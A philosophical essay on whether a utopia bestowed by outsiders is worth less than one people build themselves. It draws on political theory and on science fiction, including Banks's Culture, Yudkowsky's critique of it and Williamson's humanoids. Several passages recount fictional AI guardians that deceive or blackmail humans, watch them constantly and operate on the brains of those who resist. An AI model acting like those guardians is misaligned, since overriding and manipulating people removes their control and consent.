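The democratic explanation of what was wrong with colonialism is that colonies lacked the vote. Stilz objects by imagining that France overthrew the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same rights as a French citizen. The Libyans could then vote on everything that affected them, but Stilz thinks they would still have a claim to their own country. A joint referendum wouldn't remove that claim, because the French could outvote the Libyans on whether Libya should be independent. Ireland is a partial real example, since it elected members to the British Parliament from 1801 until independence. According to Stilz, the philosopher Lea Ypi argued in 2013 that fair political association requires agreement, which also explains what is wrong with the annexation.

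Stilz's own explanation is that a people must be able to affirm the institutions it lives under. Those institutions have to protect basic rights, and most citizens have to support them willingly and see them as a shared project. Support that comes from fear or indoctrination doesn't count. Albert Einstein reportedly said that his state mattered to him about as much as a life insurance company. Stilz grants that someone like him would lose nothing if an equally just foreign power took over, but she believes most people would protest.

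In Stilz's account, people create a state largely by keeping it going. They pay taxes, obey the law and cooperate with officials, knowing that others do too. The people of the second planet have done this for fifty years, so they are makers in Stilz's sense, although a visitor designed their courts. Her argument that citizens have an interest in living under institutions they created sounds like one for self-authorship, but it applies to these people as well.

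Her treatment of Hawaii confirms this. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Stilz argues that any reason to restore independence had lapsed, because discrimination gradually declined and 93 per cent of voters later approved statehood. The vote is weaker evidence than she suggests, because the ballot did not offer independence. But if she is right in principle, even a violent founding can stop mattering once people willingly support the result, and a peaceful gift should matter even less. In her account, history still matters mainly when it was oppressive. She compares a former colony to the wife of a reformed alcoholic, who may reasonably leave him even though he now treats her well, but the people of the second planet have no comparable mistreatment to forgive.

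Some people prefer bad rulers of their own to good foreign ones. In *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, McMahan (1996) quotes a character in Graham Greene's novel *The Comedians* who opposes Haiti's dictator, "Papa Doc" Duvalier, but might fight for him if American marines landed, because "at least he's Haitian". McMahan cites the philosopher Christopher Morris for the view that this attitude is fairly recent, and that for most of history people seemed to prefer just foreign rulers to unjust rulers of their own. If so, the attitude may owe much to colonial rule. It would then reflect a sensible distrust of foreign armies, and be weaker evidence that home rule is good for its own sake.

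### A deity's perfect laws

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that people have a separate interest in collective self-rule. I decide whom I marry, but I don't decide who wins an election, because my vote almost never changes the result. So it is hard to see how voting makes me the author of what the government does. Kolodny instead thinks democracy is valuable because unequal political power creates a social hierarchy like a caste system.

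Lovett and Zuehl (2022), in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, replied with a story about a reliable deity who creates an algorithm for making perfectly just laws. A society could replace its parliament with this algorithm. Everyone would be equally powerless, so there would be no hierarchy, and the laws would be better. They think that something of value would still be lost, and that equality can't explain the loss.

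Their explanation is joint authorship. People are joint authors of a result when it expresses an intention they share, even if none of them controls the result. They share an intention if each of them aims at doing the thing together, their plans for their own parts are compatible, and most of them will do their part if they expect enough others to do theirs. A jazz quartet can be joint authors of a performance, for example. The shared intention also has to bring about the result in the normal way. Lovett and Zuehl say that if a third party constantly arranged the world to fulfil people's joint intentions, much as Nozick's result machine would, the people might not count as joint authors of what resulted.

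Under the algorithm, people have no ruler, but they still lose later control. If the deity instead delivered one set of just laws and left parliament free to change them, much of the sense of loss would probably go. Parliament would still regret not having thought of the laws first. That seems a much smaller loss, though it still counts as one under Lovett and Zuehl's theory. When the visitor finished, the second planet's laws expressed no intention of its people. The people became joint authors only later, by amending the laws or by considering changes and deciding against them.

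Joint authorship doesn't obviously help the later generations on the first planet. Lovett and Zuehl share an old democratic worry about government by "the dead hand of the past", in which the living must obey a constitution they did not write and can't easily change. On that view, a constitution that people's great-great-grandparents fought for constrains them in much the same way as one a visitor left behind. Someone who thinks ancestors' work belongs to the living has to treat the dead as partners, as Walzer does when he says a community rests on a contract among the living, the dead and the unborn. But he calls the contract a metaphor, and the dead can't adjust to anything we do, so we can't have the quartet's kind of mutual responsiveness with them.

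Kolodny could also doubt that millions of voters resemble a quartet. Lovett and Zuehl see no limit on group size in principle, but they accept that ignorance and manipulation can spoil joint authorship. Lovett (2020) argued that if citizens are as ignorant, irrational and easily led as many political scientists believe, they miss out on this part of democracy's value. So the people of the first planet may have had less authorship during their four hundred years than "they built it" suggests.

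### From one people to all of humanity

Much of the case against outside rule depends on there being more than one people. France wrongs Libya by denying it a separate say, and colonial officials insulted their subjects by treating them as inferior to another nation. When the recipient is humanity as a whole, there may be no single group to wrong. McMahan points out that self-determination isn't desirable for every collection of people, such as all left-handed people or the combined citizens of Sweden and Japan. A group needs to be unified in some important way, for example by language, custom or politics, and humans as a whole have much less of this in common than Haitians do. Walzer likewise wrote that the only global community was one of nations, not of humanity.

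Humanity may still be the joint author of some things. When the rival states on the first planet dismantled their armies, each presumably did so on condition that the others did the same. That matches Lovett and Zuehl's account of a shared intention quite well, although the states had no common government, language or religion. So peace between peoples could be a joint achievement, at least for those who disarmed, and a visitor who imposed treaties on them overnight would have taken that chance away. Each constitution, by contrast, belongs to one people, so a visitor who wrote them all would have replaced many separate authors.

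Walzer thought that foreigners should hold back partly because they can't judge another people's history and loyalties. This argument may not apply to a far more intelligent visitor, who might understand these better than the people themselves. His fear of a single world order applies more readily. He warned that if politics in a global arena turned brutal, there would be no refuge left and no example of an alternative. A visitor who gave every nation the same constitution would create a milder form of that danger, since any mistake in it would affect them all. The visitor could reduce the danger by giving different peoples different constitutions, or by helping only those who asked.

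## Stories of benevolent aliens and rules against interference

A novel about aliens who bring order to a planet can make a reason for refusing their help vivid, and it can follow the effects of that help over decades, including ones nobody would have predicted. But the number of stories in which the help goes wrong doesn't show that it would go wrong in reality, because a story in which kind aliens arrive, cure everyone and leave has too little conflict to fill a novel.

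It is more useful to ask three questions about each story. Did the author add a hidden harm, such as a secret plan, that would make anyone object? Who tells the story, and do they have a motive to resent or excuse the benefactor? Would a reader who rejects the gift still reject it without the hidden harm?

### Clarke's Overlords

In *Childhood's End* (1953), by the British writer Arthur C. Clarke, ships appear above the world's great cities, and aliens called the Overlords take charge of international affairs. They end war, hunger and most disease. Factories make necessities almost free, and crime nearly disappears. Clarke's narrator says, "By the standard of all earlier ages, it was Utopia," a line Cox-Strong quotes in *Utopian Wasteland*.

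The first objection comes from Alexander Wainwright, the leader of a protest group called the Freedom League. LitCharts' *Childhood's End* reproduces an exchange in which he admits that the Overlords have brought peace and prosperity but complains that they have taken people's liberty. When he starts to say that man does not live by bread alone, Rikki Stormgren, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, replies that this is the first age in which everyone has been sure of getting even bread. That is a good answer to someone who would have refused the bread, but not to someone who asks why people could not have had both bread and liberty. Wainwright's complaint is about who rules, not who made the peace.

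Clarke then describes a decline in science and art, and gives a different cause for each. Few people do original research, because it seems futile to devote a lifetime to secrets that the Overlords probably uncovered long ago. Wald had the same fear about alien knowledge. Nobody has produced an outstanding new painting or symphony for a generation, because the end of strife has meant "the virtual end of creative art". Fantastic Metropolis attributes both declines to the Overlords' presence, which stifled curiosity. But Clarke blames peace for the decline in art, and a people that made peace by itself would have the same problem. It is also doubtful that art needs strife, since Sweden has been at peace since 1814 and has produced August Strindberg and Ingmar Bergman.

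Clarke also wrote about a utopia that humans built themselves, the city of Diaspar in *The City and the Stars*, which Huntington (1974) discusses in *The Unity of Childhood's End*. The city supplies every pleasure its citizens can imagine and its central computer tyrannizes nobody, yet the citizens have lost their curiosity. Huntington thinks that Clarke objects to perfected technology itself, because its success makes the daring that produced it useless. Clarke finally blames the founders, though, who built the city out of fear. If the people of Diaspar stagnate as badly as those under the Overlords, being given a utopia isn't what causes the stagnation.

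Some people in *Childhood's End* try to recover what they have lost by founding New Athens, an island artists' colony where they cook their own meals and run everything by committee. LitCharts calls the colony a success, with breakthroughs in every art except painting, but Samuelson (1973) says the colonists see no real value in what they make. Both could be right, since people can do good work and still think it pointless. To the extent that the colony succeeds, people can revive the arts under the Overlords by choosing to do more for themselves.

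The hidden harm emerges at the end, when children begin to develop psychic powers and Karellen, the Overlord in charge of Earth, admits that the occupation rested on "a vast deception". The Overlords serve the Overmind, a bodiless intelligence that absorbs other species, and they have kept humanity safe until its children were ready to join. The children leave their parents, merge and consume the Earth as they depart. Most of the people of New Athens kill themselves by blowing up their island.

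Cox-Strong concludes that the Overlords were never benevolent, and that a golden age with no future was really a wasteland. That goes too far, because forty good years are still good even if the host who provided them had bad plans. The Overlords also say that they saved humanity from destroying itself. If that is true, people without them would have had neither the golden age nor a future. But Samuelson points out that the Overlords repeatedly deceive people about their mission, so there is little reason to trust what they say.

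The merger with the Overmind is a second, stranger gift. Huntington writes that humans reach it "by grace, not by man's own works". The children cannot refuse the merger, and Clarke describes their faces as "emptier than the faces of the dead" (quoted in Candelaria's *The Overlord's Burden*). A reader horrified by this is reacting to parents losing their children, which has little to do with whether receiving peace was bad.

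Clarke also limits whose experience we see. Samuelson notes that every episode involves one of four male characters: Stormgren, Karellen, a frustrated explorer and a father who moves his family to New Athens. No chapter follows a woman who was hungry until the Overlords came. Without the Overmind, the Overlords would still rule and forbid humans to travel to the stars, so many readers would still object. If the Overlords had also gone home after fifty years and left space open, nearly all the characters' complaints would be gone, except boredom like that James felt at Chautauqua.

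### The Strugatskys on both sides of the gift

In *Hard to Be a God* (1964), by the Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, the advanced visitors are humans. Earth has become communist, and its Institute of Experimental History has placed agents in Arkanar, a medieval kingdom on another planet. According to EBSCO's *Hard to Be a God by Boris Strugatsky*, their task is to guide the planet towards socialism. Penguin Random House's blurb for a German edition, *Es ist schwer, ein Gott zu sein*, says instead that their highest rule is to stay unknown and neutral and never intervene. In the novel, their position is less clear than either description. One agent, who lives as the nobleman Don Rumata, smuggles scholars to safety when the minister Don Reba begins to persecute them, but he may not kill Reba or lead a revolt. Reba seizes power anyway, and after his men kill the woman Rumata loves,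 Rumata takes his swords and cuts his way through the city.

Two conversations in the novel are more useful than its bloody ending. In one, the rebel leader Arata, who knows roughly what Rumata is, asks him for superior weapons. Rumata refuses because he thinks the victors would become new oppressors. Arata replies that Rumata has already weakened him, because he used to fight every battle as if it were his last and now saves himself for later ones that Rumata might join. Strange Horizons (2015) puts the line "You shouldn't have come down from the sky" at the head of its review. Arata has received almost nothing from Rumata, so even the hope of help can make people depend on it.

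In the other conversation, Rumata asks the physician Budach what he would ask of a god. Budach starts with plenty of food and clothing. Rumata objects that the strong would take it from the weak, and that if the god punished the strong, others would become strong in their place. Budach finally suggests that the god make people love work and knowledge above everything else. Rumata says that this would deprive humanity of its history and be the same as wiping it out and creating a new one. Budach then asks that people be left alone to go their own way. Rumata answers that his heart is full of pity and he can't do that.

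Most of this exchange is about consequences. Every suggestion but the last would fail because of what people would do with the gift. The last would work, but Rumata rejects it for almost the same reason that Walzer gave for not drugging the Algerians' water. The story doesn't consider the kind of gift that the second planet received, in which people keep their own characters and the institutions still work. It is doubtful that such a gift is possible in Arkanar, but this doubt doesn't extend to such gifts in general.

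The Strugatskys reversed the situation in *The Time Wanderers* (1985). Humans who secretly speed up other peoples' progress are now called "progressors", and Toivo Glumov was one for three years. He says he brought people nothing but good and they were right to hate him for it, because the gods came without asking permission. Back on Earth, he investigates a series of unexplained events and suspects that the Wanderers, a much older civilization, are doing the same to humans. The Ludens turn out to be responsible. They are people of human birth with latent mental powers who consider themselves a separate species. Glumov discovers that he could become one, joins them as a sort of ambassador, and soon stops answering his friends.

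The Ludens experiment on people and alter their minds, which would be reason enough to object to them. The story is also told by Glumov's colleague Maxim Kammerer, a professional investigator whose job is to be suspicious. But Glumov objects to being improved before anyone knows about the Ludens, because he has done it to others. A reader who approves of Rumata's rescues but resents the Wanderers should explain the difference. It could be that Rumata's scholars were about to die while humanity in Glumov's time was thriving, or only that we are the recipients in the second case.

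### Brin's wolflings

In the American writer David Brin's Uplift novels, which began with *Sundiver* in 1980, nearly every spacefaring species owes its intelligence to an older one, its patron, which "uplifted" it from an animal state by breeding and genetic engineering. The new species then serves its patron for 100,000 years. Humans have no known patron. Many aliens look down on them as "wolflings", and some humans are ashamed enough to hope that a patron uplifted them in secret and abandoned them. Others proudly insist that humans evolved without help.

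Being a wolfling is an odd thing to be proud of, because natural selection produced human intelligence and our ancestors didn't choose it. So a wolfling can't be proud of having chosen her intelligence or worked for it. She may be glad that she owes nobody anything, and she has good reason to be, since the alternative is a debt of 100,000 years. If patrons gave intelligence freely and left, much of the reason to prefer being a wolfling would disappear.

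Humans in the novels can also be proud of doing their own research, which sometimes lets them surprise much stronger enemies. The other species rely on a galactic Library of inherited knowledge and rarely investigate anything for themselves. The humans' advantage comes from a habit of self-reliance, which a species with a patron could acquire too.

Humans are also patrons, having uplifted chimpanzees and dolphins. They try to treat both species more as partners than as servants, but in *The Uplift War* (1987) the chimpanzees resent human control over which of them may have children. Uplift differs from the visitor's gift because the recipients couldn't have asked for it or refused it. No chimpanzee could understand the offer before uplift, and any chimpanzee who judges it afterwards is a product of it, a difficulty that parents face in a milder form.

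### The Prime Directive

The Prime Directive is a rule in the American television franchise *Star Trek*. It forbids the crews of Starfleet, which serves an alliance of planets called the Federation, to interfere in the natural development of other societies, especially those without space travel. Characters give several reasons for the rule, and captains sometimes break it.

In the Star Trek episode "The Apple" (1967), the people of a tropical planet live without illness, old age or bad weather under the care of a machine called Vaal, which they feed in return. They have no children and seem to have learned nothing for thousands of years. Spock, the ship's science officer, thinks their society works for them, while the doctor, McCoy, calls it stagnation. Captain Kirk destroys Vaal and tells the people that they will now grow their own food and like their freedom. The plot makes his choice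 easy, because Vaal is pulling his ship out of the sky and has ordered the inhabitants to kill his landing party. Without those threats, Kirk would be taking away people's health and long lives because he disapproved of how they lived. He also imposes their freedom from outside, so they are given it just as they were given good weather.

Captain Picard gives the best-known defence of the rule in "Symbiosis" (1988). One planet sells another a drug that the buyers believe is treating a plague. The plague ended long ago, and the buyers are addicts. Picard refuses to tell them, saying that history has shown interference in less developed civilizations to be "invariably disastrous", however good the intentions. But foreign money, vaccine and staff helped many poor countries eradicate smallpox, so interference is not invariably disastrous. Picard also decides what should happen to the addicts without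 explaining it to them. He refuses to give the planets parts for their failing cargo ships, knowing that the trade will stop and the addicts will go through withdrawal.

"Homeward" (1994) tests the rule against interference at its harshest. A planet is losing its atmosphere, and Picard refuses to save its people. Nikolai Rozhenko, a human observer stationed there, secretly beams one village into a simulation aboard Picard's ship. The villagers think they are walking to a new home, while the ship carries them to another planet. Appeals to self-reliance or natural development fail against this secret gift, because without it the villagers would die. But one villager, Vorin, wanders out of the simulation and learns everything. He can't bear to tell the others or to keep it from them, and he kills himself. His death shows that a benevolent lie can isolate whoever discovers it. It is weak evidence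 about the gift itself, because Vorin also learned that day that his world was dead.

The rule against interference looks best from the point of view of the officers who have to apply it, and the stories give very few lines to the people on the planet who would have died under it. The officers are powerful, often ignorant of local politics and only passing through, so a strict rule protects them from deciding a planet's fate when their judgment is poor.

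### Asimov's cautious guardians

In *The End of Eternity* (1955), by the American writer Isaac Asimov, the guardians are humans who belong to Eternity, an organization outside ordinary time that can alter history. They make the smallest change that will prevent the most suffering. Andrew Harlan, an Eternity technician, tampers with a vehicle's clutch so that a student misses a lecture and takes up a different career. This delays an invention and prevents a war in a later century. Ordinary people believe that Eternity only organizes trade between centuries.

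Noÿs Lambent, a woman from the distant future, tells Harlan that Eternity's policy of always choosing safety has eliminated dangerous projects, including space travel. When humans finally reach the stars, other species have already taken them. People come home, lose heart, have fewer children and die out. Harlan lets Eternity vanish from history, and a different humanity develops atomic weapons in 1945 and eventually spreads across the galaxy.

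The twist that humanity goes extinct strengthens the case against Eternity. If the galaxy had still been empty, or if people had been content at home, it would be harder to say whom Eternity had harmed, since it prevented wars and the people whose lives it altered never knew any others. Readers might still dislike its secrecy and permanent control, and regret that every century had become cautious in the same way. Harlan is a poor judge of Eternity because he is in love with Noÿs and furious with his superiors. Noÿs is intervening too, and humanity owes its freedom at the end to this last secret change. Her people studied the possible histories and picked this one, and she plans to send a letter to Italy to speed up atomic research.

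*From the Journal of an Alien Observer*, Engdahl's 1970 essay in the voice of an alien watching Earth, makes a similar argument for leaving dangers in place. The alien suggests that poverty, overpopulation and war may be "essential spurs" that push a species to colonize other worlds before its own gives out. This may be true of some dangers, but it is a suspiciously convenient belief for an observer who has watched wars without intervening, and the same reasoning would justify ignoring almost any disaster.

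### Four reasons to leave people alone

Characters in these stories give four reasons against interference, often several at once. We can tell the reasons apart by asking what a benefactor could do about each.

| Reason | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Arata saves himself for battles that Rumata might join | The benefactor leaves for good, and everyone knows it |
| Lost variety | Eternity eliminates every risky project | Different help for different peoples, or none for some |
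| Ignorance of consequences | Picard's claim about the history of interference | Better foresight, or small steps that people can reverse |
| Authorship | Budach asks the god to let people go their own way | Nothing, unless people do the work themselves |

The visitor to the second planet left for good, and the story stipulates that its gift worked. Lost variety could still be a fault if every nation received the same laws. Otherwise the only remaining objection is that the people didn't make their utopia themselves, and the stories offer little support for that objection on its own. Budach comes nearest to making it, but he speaks in despair after a string of gifts that would have failed. Brin's humans boast of having evolved intelligence without help, but evolution wasn't something they did. The Star Trek captains talk constantly about a culture's right to its own development, but the writers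 nearly always add a deadly machine or a drug trade to keep the plot moving, so we rarely see whether the captains would respect that right without one.

This may be a limit of fiction rather than a fact about value, because regret at not having made one's own peace is a quiet feeling and hard to build a plot on.

### Aliens who bring socialism

Some people have hoped that aliens would come to help us. In *Are Aliens Who Visit Earth Likely to Be Socialist?*, Gittlitz and Pein disagree about whether that hope makes sense. Gittlitz has written a book about the Posadists, a communist sect from Argentina who believed the pilots of flying saucers had come in peace to help humanity overcome capitalism. Their leader, J. Posadas, argued in 1968 that a civilization able to cross hundreds of light years must have an "infinitely superior" social organization, free of struggle and antagonism. Gittlitz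 rejects much of what the sect believed but accepts this argument, because a species divided by class and nation would probably destroy itself before it could travel so far.

Pein replies that technology does not determine politics, citing Elon Musk and Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for the Nazis and then for the United States. He also asks how anyone would check that the visitors were socialists. Posadas's argument doesn't show that aliens who had abolished conflict among themselves would be kind to strangers. Gittlitz reports that Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, who were optimistic about aliens, admitted that visitors might treat us as the conquistadors treated Native Americans.

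The hope is also awkward for Marxists, because the rules that Karl Marx drafted in 1864 for the International Workingmen's Association begin with the statement that the working classes must win their emancipation themselves. He could have meant that nobody else would do it for them, or that it would not be emancipation if somebody did. Marxists could welcome friendly aliens on the first reading, but on the second, no visitor could bring what the Posadists were waiting for. Gittlitz ends up closer to Marx than to Posadas, since he expects working people to transform the Earth before they set out for the stars. The Strugatskys had already imagined such people arriving on another world. Their visitors to Arkanar are socialists from a world without poverty or war, but the kingdom they hope to help falls to Don Reba.

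## Stories of people living under benevolent machines

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks also wrote about socialists from space, who usually win in his books. Most of his science fiction concerns the Culture, a civilization of about thirty trillion people without money, poverty or written laws. In a 2010 interview with Roberts (2014), he called its citizens "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". The Culture has no secret plan to harvest its citizens, so readers can't dismiss it as easily as the Overlords' golden age. But machines far more intelligent than any human run it permanently.

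### What the Minds do and what people decide

These machines, called Minds, each control a starship or an Orbital, a ring-shaped artificial world that can hold tens of billions of people. The Minds manage transport, manufacturing and communications. Humans live for three and a half to four centuries, and can switch off pain at will and release drugs from glands in their heads. A small robot follows anyone who commits murder for the rest of their life to prevent them from killing again.

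Banks (1994) wrote in *A Few Notes on the Culture* that the Culture began about nine thousand years ago, when ships and habitats from seven or eight human-like species banded together to escape the states and companies that controlled them, and their artificial intelligences (AIs) cooperated. So the Culture is a built utopia, and its schools teach that earlier generations "assiduously worked for" its easy life. But for nearly all of its history AIs have designed their successors, and humans' part in building the Culture has shrunk.

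Humans can still vote. Banks wrote that anyone may propose a ballot on any issue, and that everyone the result affects, human or machine, has one vote. A machine then usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers with little power of their own. He called the levers of power widely distributed and "very short". Humans aboard a ship have less to vote on, because the Mind is in effect the ship. They may ask for a detour to watch a supernova, and even an arrogant ship will at least pretend to listen.

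Before the Culture fought the Idirans, an empire on a religious mission, its ships and habitats each voted on whether to go to war. The minority that opposed the war declared itself neutral and split off. Individuals may also leave, but they lose the Culture's technology.

*The Player of Games* (1988) is less flattering to the Culture. Jernau Gurgeh, one of its best game players, grows bored and cheats in a match. An intelligent robot blackmails him into working for Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilizations. He travels to an empire that chooses its emperor through a vast board game, and his success in the game brings down the regime. Contact's secret service, Special Circumstances, planned all of this, including the blackmail, and for most of the novel Gurgeh thinks he is only playing. On Bradford's account of achievement, he can take credit for the game but hardly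 for the regime's fall, because he didn't understand how his moves would cause it.

### The urge not to feel useless

The narrator of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel, says the Culture can meet every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless", and that only Contact's good works among poorer civilizations justify the pleasant life everyone else leads. Banks wrote in his essay that humans would find mere enjoyment slightly empty, and that Contact lets them feel "vicariously useful". He told Roberts that at its worst the Culture is like the lady of the manor taking bread to the villagers. He thought this was better than nothing, and said the Culture, unlike the lady's husband, had not caused the poverty it relieved.

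These people feel useless in a society that their own ancestors built. As in Bostrom's solved world, they object to where progress has led, not to who brought it about.

Feeling useful at second hand probably can't help much. A citizen who surfs all day can be proud that the Culture ended a famine somewhere, much as a child on the first planet can be proud of the last treaty. But Minds planned the relief and could have done it without any humans, so her pride makes sense only if "we" includes the Minds. Banks gives some reason to include them, because they vote as citizens and descend from machines that her ancestors' allies built. If they belong, the Culture as a whole is still the author of everything it does, even though its humans no longer contribute.

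*Look to Windward* (2000) is about the same problem in art. Ziller, a composer from another species, asks a Mind whether it could write music as good as his. It says that it could, and compares composing to climbing a mountain whose summit people can also reach by air. This is a fair defence of things people do for their own sake, but like the case for games in Bostrom's solved world, it doesn't apply to work that somebody needs.

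Any citizen can hear the premiere of Ziller's new symphony in a simulation so perfect that its makers have to add cues to show that it isn't real. People still want seats. They reinvent money by inviting guests they can't stand to dinner, and agreeing to go camping with them, in exchange for tickets. Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, takes this to show that even the Culture can't abolish scarcity. The live and simulated concerts are also close to a matched pair, because the music sounds the same in both. But they differ in whether the listener is there, which is Nozick's concern with reality. To learn whether the audience cares about authorship, Banks would have had to offer them a live premiere of an equally good symphony by the Mind.

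In the 1989 novella "The State of the Art", a Contact ship secretly visits Earth in 1977. Diziet Sma, one of its human crew, wants the Culture to intervene, while a colleague recommends destroying the planet. The Culture leaves Earth alone as a control group for judging the effects of its help elsewhere. Earth's people keep the chance to make their own future only because they are useful for comparison, and millions whom the Culture might have saved will die.

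Another of the crew, Dervley Linter, has his Culture enhancements removed and stays, because life on Earth seems more real to him. He dies in a street attack in New York. His choice deserves respect because he bore the consequences himself, but it is not evidence that he valued living in a world he had helped to make, since he had less part in making Earth than in making the Culture. He was probably drawn to the danger and seriousness that James found lacking at Chautauqua.

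### Yudkowsky's world without Minds

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Amputation of Destiny* that the trouble with the Culture is that the Minds exist at all. He starts from C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children go to war against the White Witch, but the lion Aslan defeats her and could have done so without them. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense if the children had led the armies on their own. He argues that the Minds have likewise taken the role of main character from the Culture's humans.

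He then asks whether you would prefer to have the same technology, lifespan, wealth, freedom and opportunity with the Minds or without them. He expects many people to choose the world without Minds. He answers the objection that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth by saying that this makes the Minds a necessary evil, which people accept for the sake of the wealth.

He doesn't oppose greater minds as such, but he would like existing people to grow in intelligence at a comfortable pace until they are Minds themselves, and then decide what other beings to create. Until then, he wants the first superintelligence to have no experiences of its own, if possible. Creating a new kind of conscious being can't be undone, and he thinks no single person should decide for everyone that other beings will succeed humanity.

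He doesn't think good works abroad solve the problem. If life in the Culture is good enough, it doesn't need charity to justify it, and if it isn't, the Culture should change it. Rescuing people can't give life lasting meaning, since the rescuers will eventually run out of people to rescue. A Mind could also do the work faster and better, so the humans in Contact have been given "cute little roles" to make them feel needed. He concludes that people need to make their own destiny, and that superintelligences should stay out of the areas where people do so, or else people who live beside them should have different emotions.

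His pair changes several features at once. The Minds govern, do the useful work and outclass everyone, so a reader could prefer the second world for any of these reasons. Varying the case helps separate them. If the Minds retired to the bottom of the sea and never spoke again, they would still outclass everyone, but people would govern and work as before. Anyone who still objected to the Minds would share Wald's sense of humiliation. If the Minds instead went on curing diseases but obeyed every human vote, people would be in charge but would still have little to do that anybody needed. The assumption that both worlds offer "the same quality of life" also has an old difficulty. If people need to be needed, as he says they do, quality of life is lower in a world that doesn't meet that need.

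He would welcome a superintelligence with no experiences that ended disease and hunger overnight, as long as people kept the decisions about what came next. So his ideal future could begin as a utopia humanity is given. He cares that people shape what comes afterward, and the people of the second planet do that too.

One reply from readers of Yudkowsky's essay was that the Culture's humans do need the Minds, because some people will always try to seize power and only something like a Mind can protect the rest. If so, the Minds are the just master that Kant thought humanity could never find. But a Mind could protect people from tyrants without also curing every illness and writing better symphonies. Yudkowsky could also accept the reply in full and still consider dependence on such a guard a loss worth accepting.

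Others asked why the humans don't simply become Minds. Yudkowsky proposes this himself and complains that it doesn't happen in the novels. But people will want to grow at different speeds, and if even one person gets far ahead, that person can make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, just as the machines did. Yudkowsky suggested letting time run at different rates for different people, so that nobody falls behind. Critics answered that people care a great deal about how fast they live compared with their friends, and that society would split into groups who could hardly talk to one another. Restricting everyone to a common pace would avoid this, but forbidding people to become smarter too quickly seems at odds with liberating them.

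A more basic objection was that Yudkowsky's case rests on intuition alone, and that his tastes may be unusual. He replied that with values this basic, all anyone can do is describe the alternatives vividly and see which one people want. That is reasonable, but then other people's answers count as evidence too. One reader said he would welcome greater minds for the variety. He would never be the main character anyway, so he only cared that the story continued. He had a point, since most humans have lived without influencing the course of history, and few seem to have thought their lives pointless because of it. Yudkowsky could still say that they mattered to their families and villages, and that a Mind better at nursing and farming would threaten even that.

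### Pets, converts and a winning strategy

In *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, the blogger Boris the Brave (2025) deliberately reads the books against their author's intention. He finds the Culture's citizens suspiciously alike. Even Gurgeh, supposedly an oddity, shares nearly all his neighbours' values, and the Culture has to recruit an outsider when it needs someone ruthless. The Culture is so wealthy that a fanatic could raise an army of clones and teach them anything, yet nobody has. He concludes that the Minds must have shaped the population through genetic changes or very subtle propaganda, and that they treat humans more like pets than independent agents.

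He treats everything in the novels as fact within their world, which rules out the simplest explanation for the characters' similarity, that one man invented them all. Banks's essay also mentions megalomaniacs, whom the Culture steers into elaborate games, and people who emigrate in search of the rewards it won't give them. The absence of clone armies is better evidence, since a custom of having one child each would surely fail somewhere among trillions of people. But any decent society would stop a man from breeding an army. The best evidence for his view is Marain, the Culture's artificial language, which Banks told Roberts contains "encouragements to think clearly and rationally". Gurgeh's character changes when he speaks the empire's language for months, and his robot companion notices. Marain is a much milder influence than the chemical in Walzer's Algeria, because people can learn other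 languages and argue in them, but it raises the same doubt about how far a contented people's approval counts as evidence in favor of whoever shaped that approval.

Jacobs is less hostile and finds the flaw in the Culture's foreign policy. He thinks a society without struggles at home will always need struggles abroad. He also doubts the Minds' foresight. In *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly promotes reform among the Chelgrians, who have a strict caste system, and causes a civil war in which billions die. Banks said in the interview that the Culture admits its guilt and corrects its statistics. That is to its credit, but the Chelgrians who died never agreed to the risk. Jacobs himself notes that Contact appears in every novel because that is where the conflict is. We see little of the billions of people who stay at home, so we can't tell how many of them need struggles abroad.

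Heath's *Why the Culture Wins* compares the Culture to a chain letter, which spreads because it is good at getting people to pass it on. Technology has solved the problems that used to decide which cultures survived, and the Minds make the important decisions, leaving humans with hobbies. Heath argues that hobbies can't give a life meaning, because you could drop them and nothing would change. So citizens find their purpose in Contact, which converts other societies, whose people then need the same purpose. Horza, the shape-changing hero of *Consider Phlebas*, sides with the Idirans because, though their religion is cruel, they at least take something seriously.

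Heath's claim about hobbies is true of stamp collecting, but citizens of the Culture also have children and old friends. Relationships are an exception here, just as they are in Bostrom's solved world. Heath's account fits the novels' narrators better than the citizens who never appear in them.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, drew the opposite lesson in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He took Gurgeh's victory, in a game that a ruthless empire had designed, as an example of how decency can prevail. Lockwood, in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, quotes him explaining that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" because they add up "a million small decisions that have clear moral force". But Gurgeh's victory came from a few Minds choosing the target and deceiving him, not from a million small decisions. Winning is also weak evidence of goodness, since Heath's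 chain letter can spread without being good.

Amodei did address the fear of uselessness, suggesting that people could still spend years on a difficult project with a complex strategy, as researchers and founders of companies do now. But once a machine could finish the project in a few hours, it would be another of the artificial purposes that Bostrom describes, so under his suggestion, people would be doing work that nobody needed.

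The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026) report in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called Banks's Culture series the best picture of a future with human-level AI, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have also recommended Banks. In their view, the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, and so help to take politics out of a question that citizens should decide. A reader can share Amodei's liking for the Culture's tolerance without wanting its government, but the novels don't show the tolerance surviving without that government. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity is about to be "handed almost unimaginable power", which makes the power sound like something given to us, although his own company is building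 it.

### Williamson's humanoids and Chiang's metahumans

The American writer Jack Williamson described much worse guardians in "With Folded Hands" (1947). Sleek black robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town and offer their services free. Their Prime Directive orders them "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Almost any activity can cause harm, so they gradually forbid almost everything. They watch everyone constantly, and they operate on the brains of people who resist or stay unhappy. Sledge, the scientist who invented them to prevent another war, tries to destroy them and fails. After they operate on him, he remembers none of it and feels fine. The story ends with Underhill, a salesman whose business they have ruined, sitting with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

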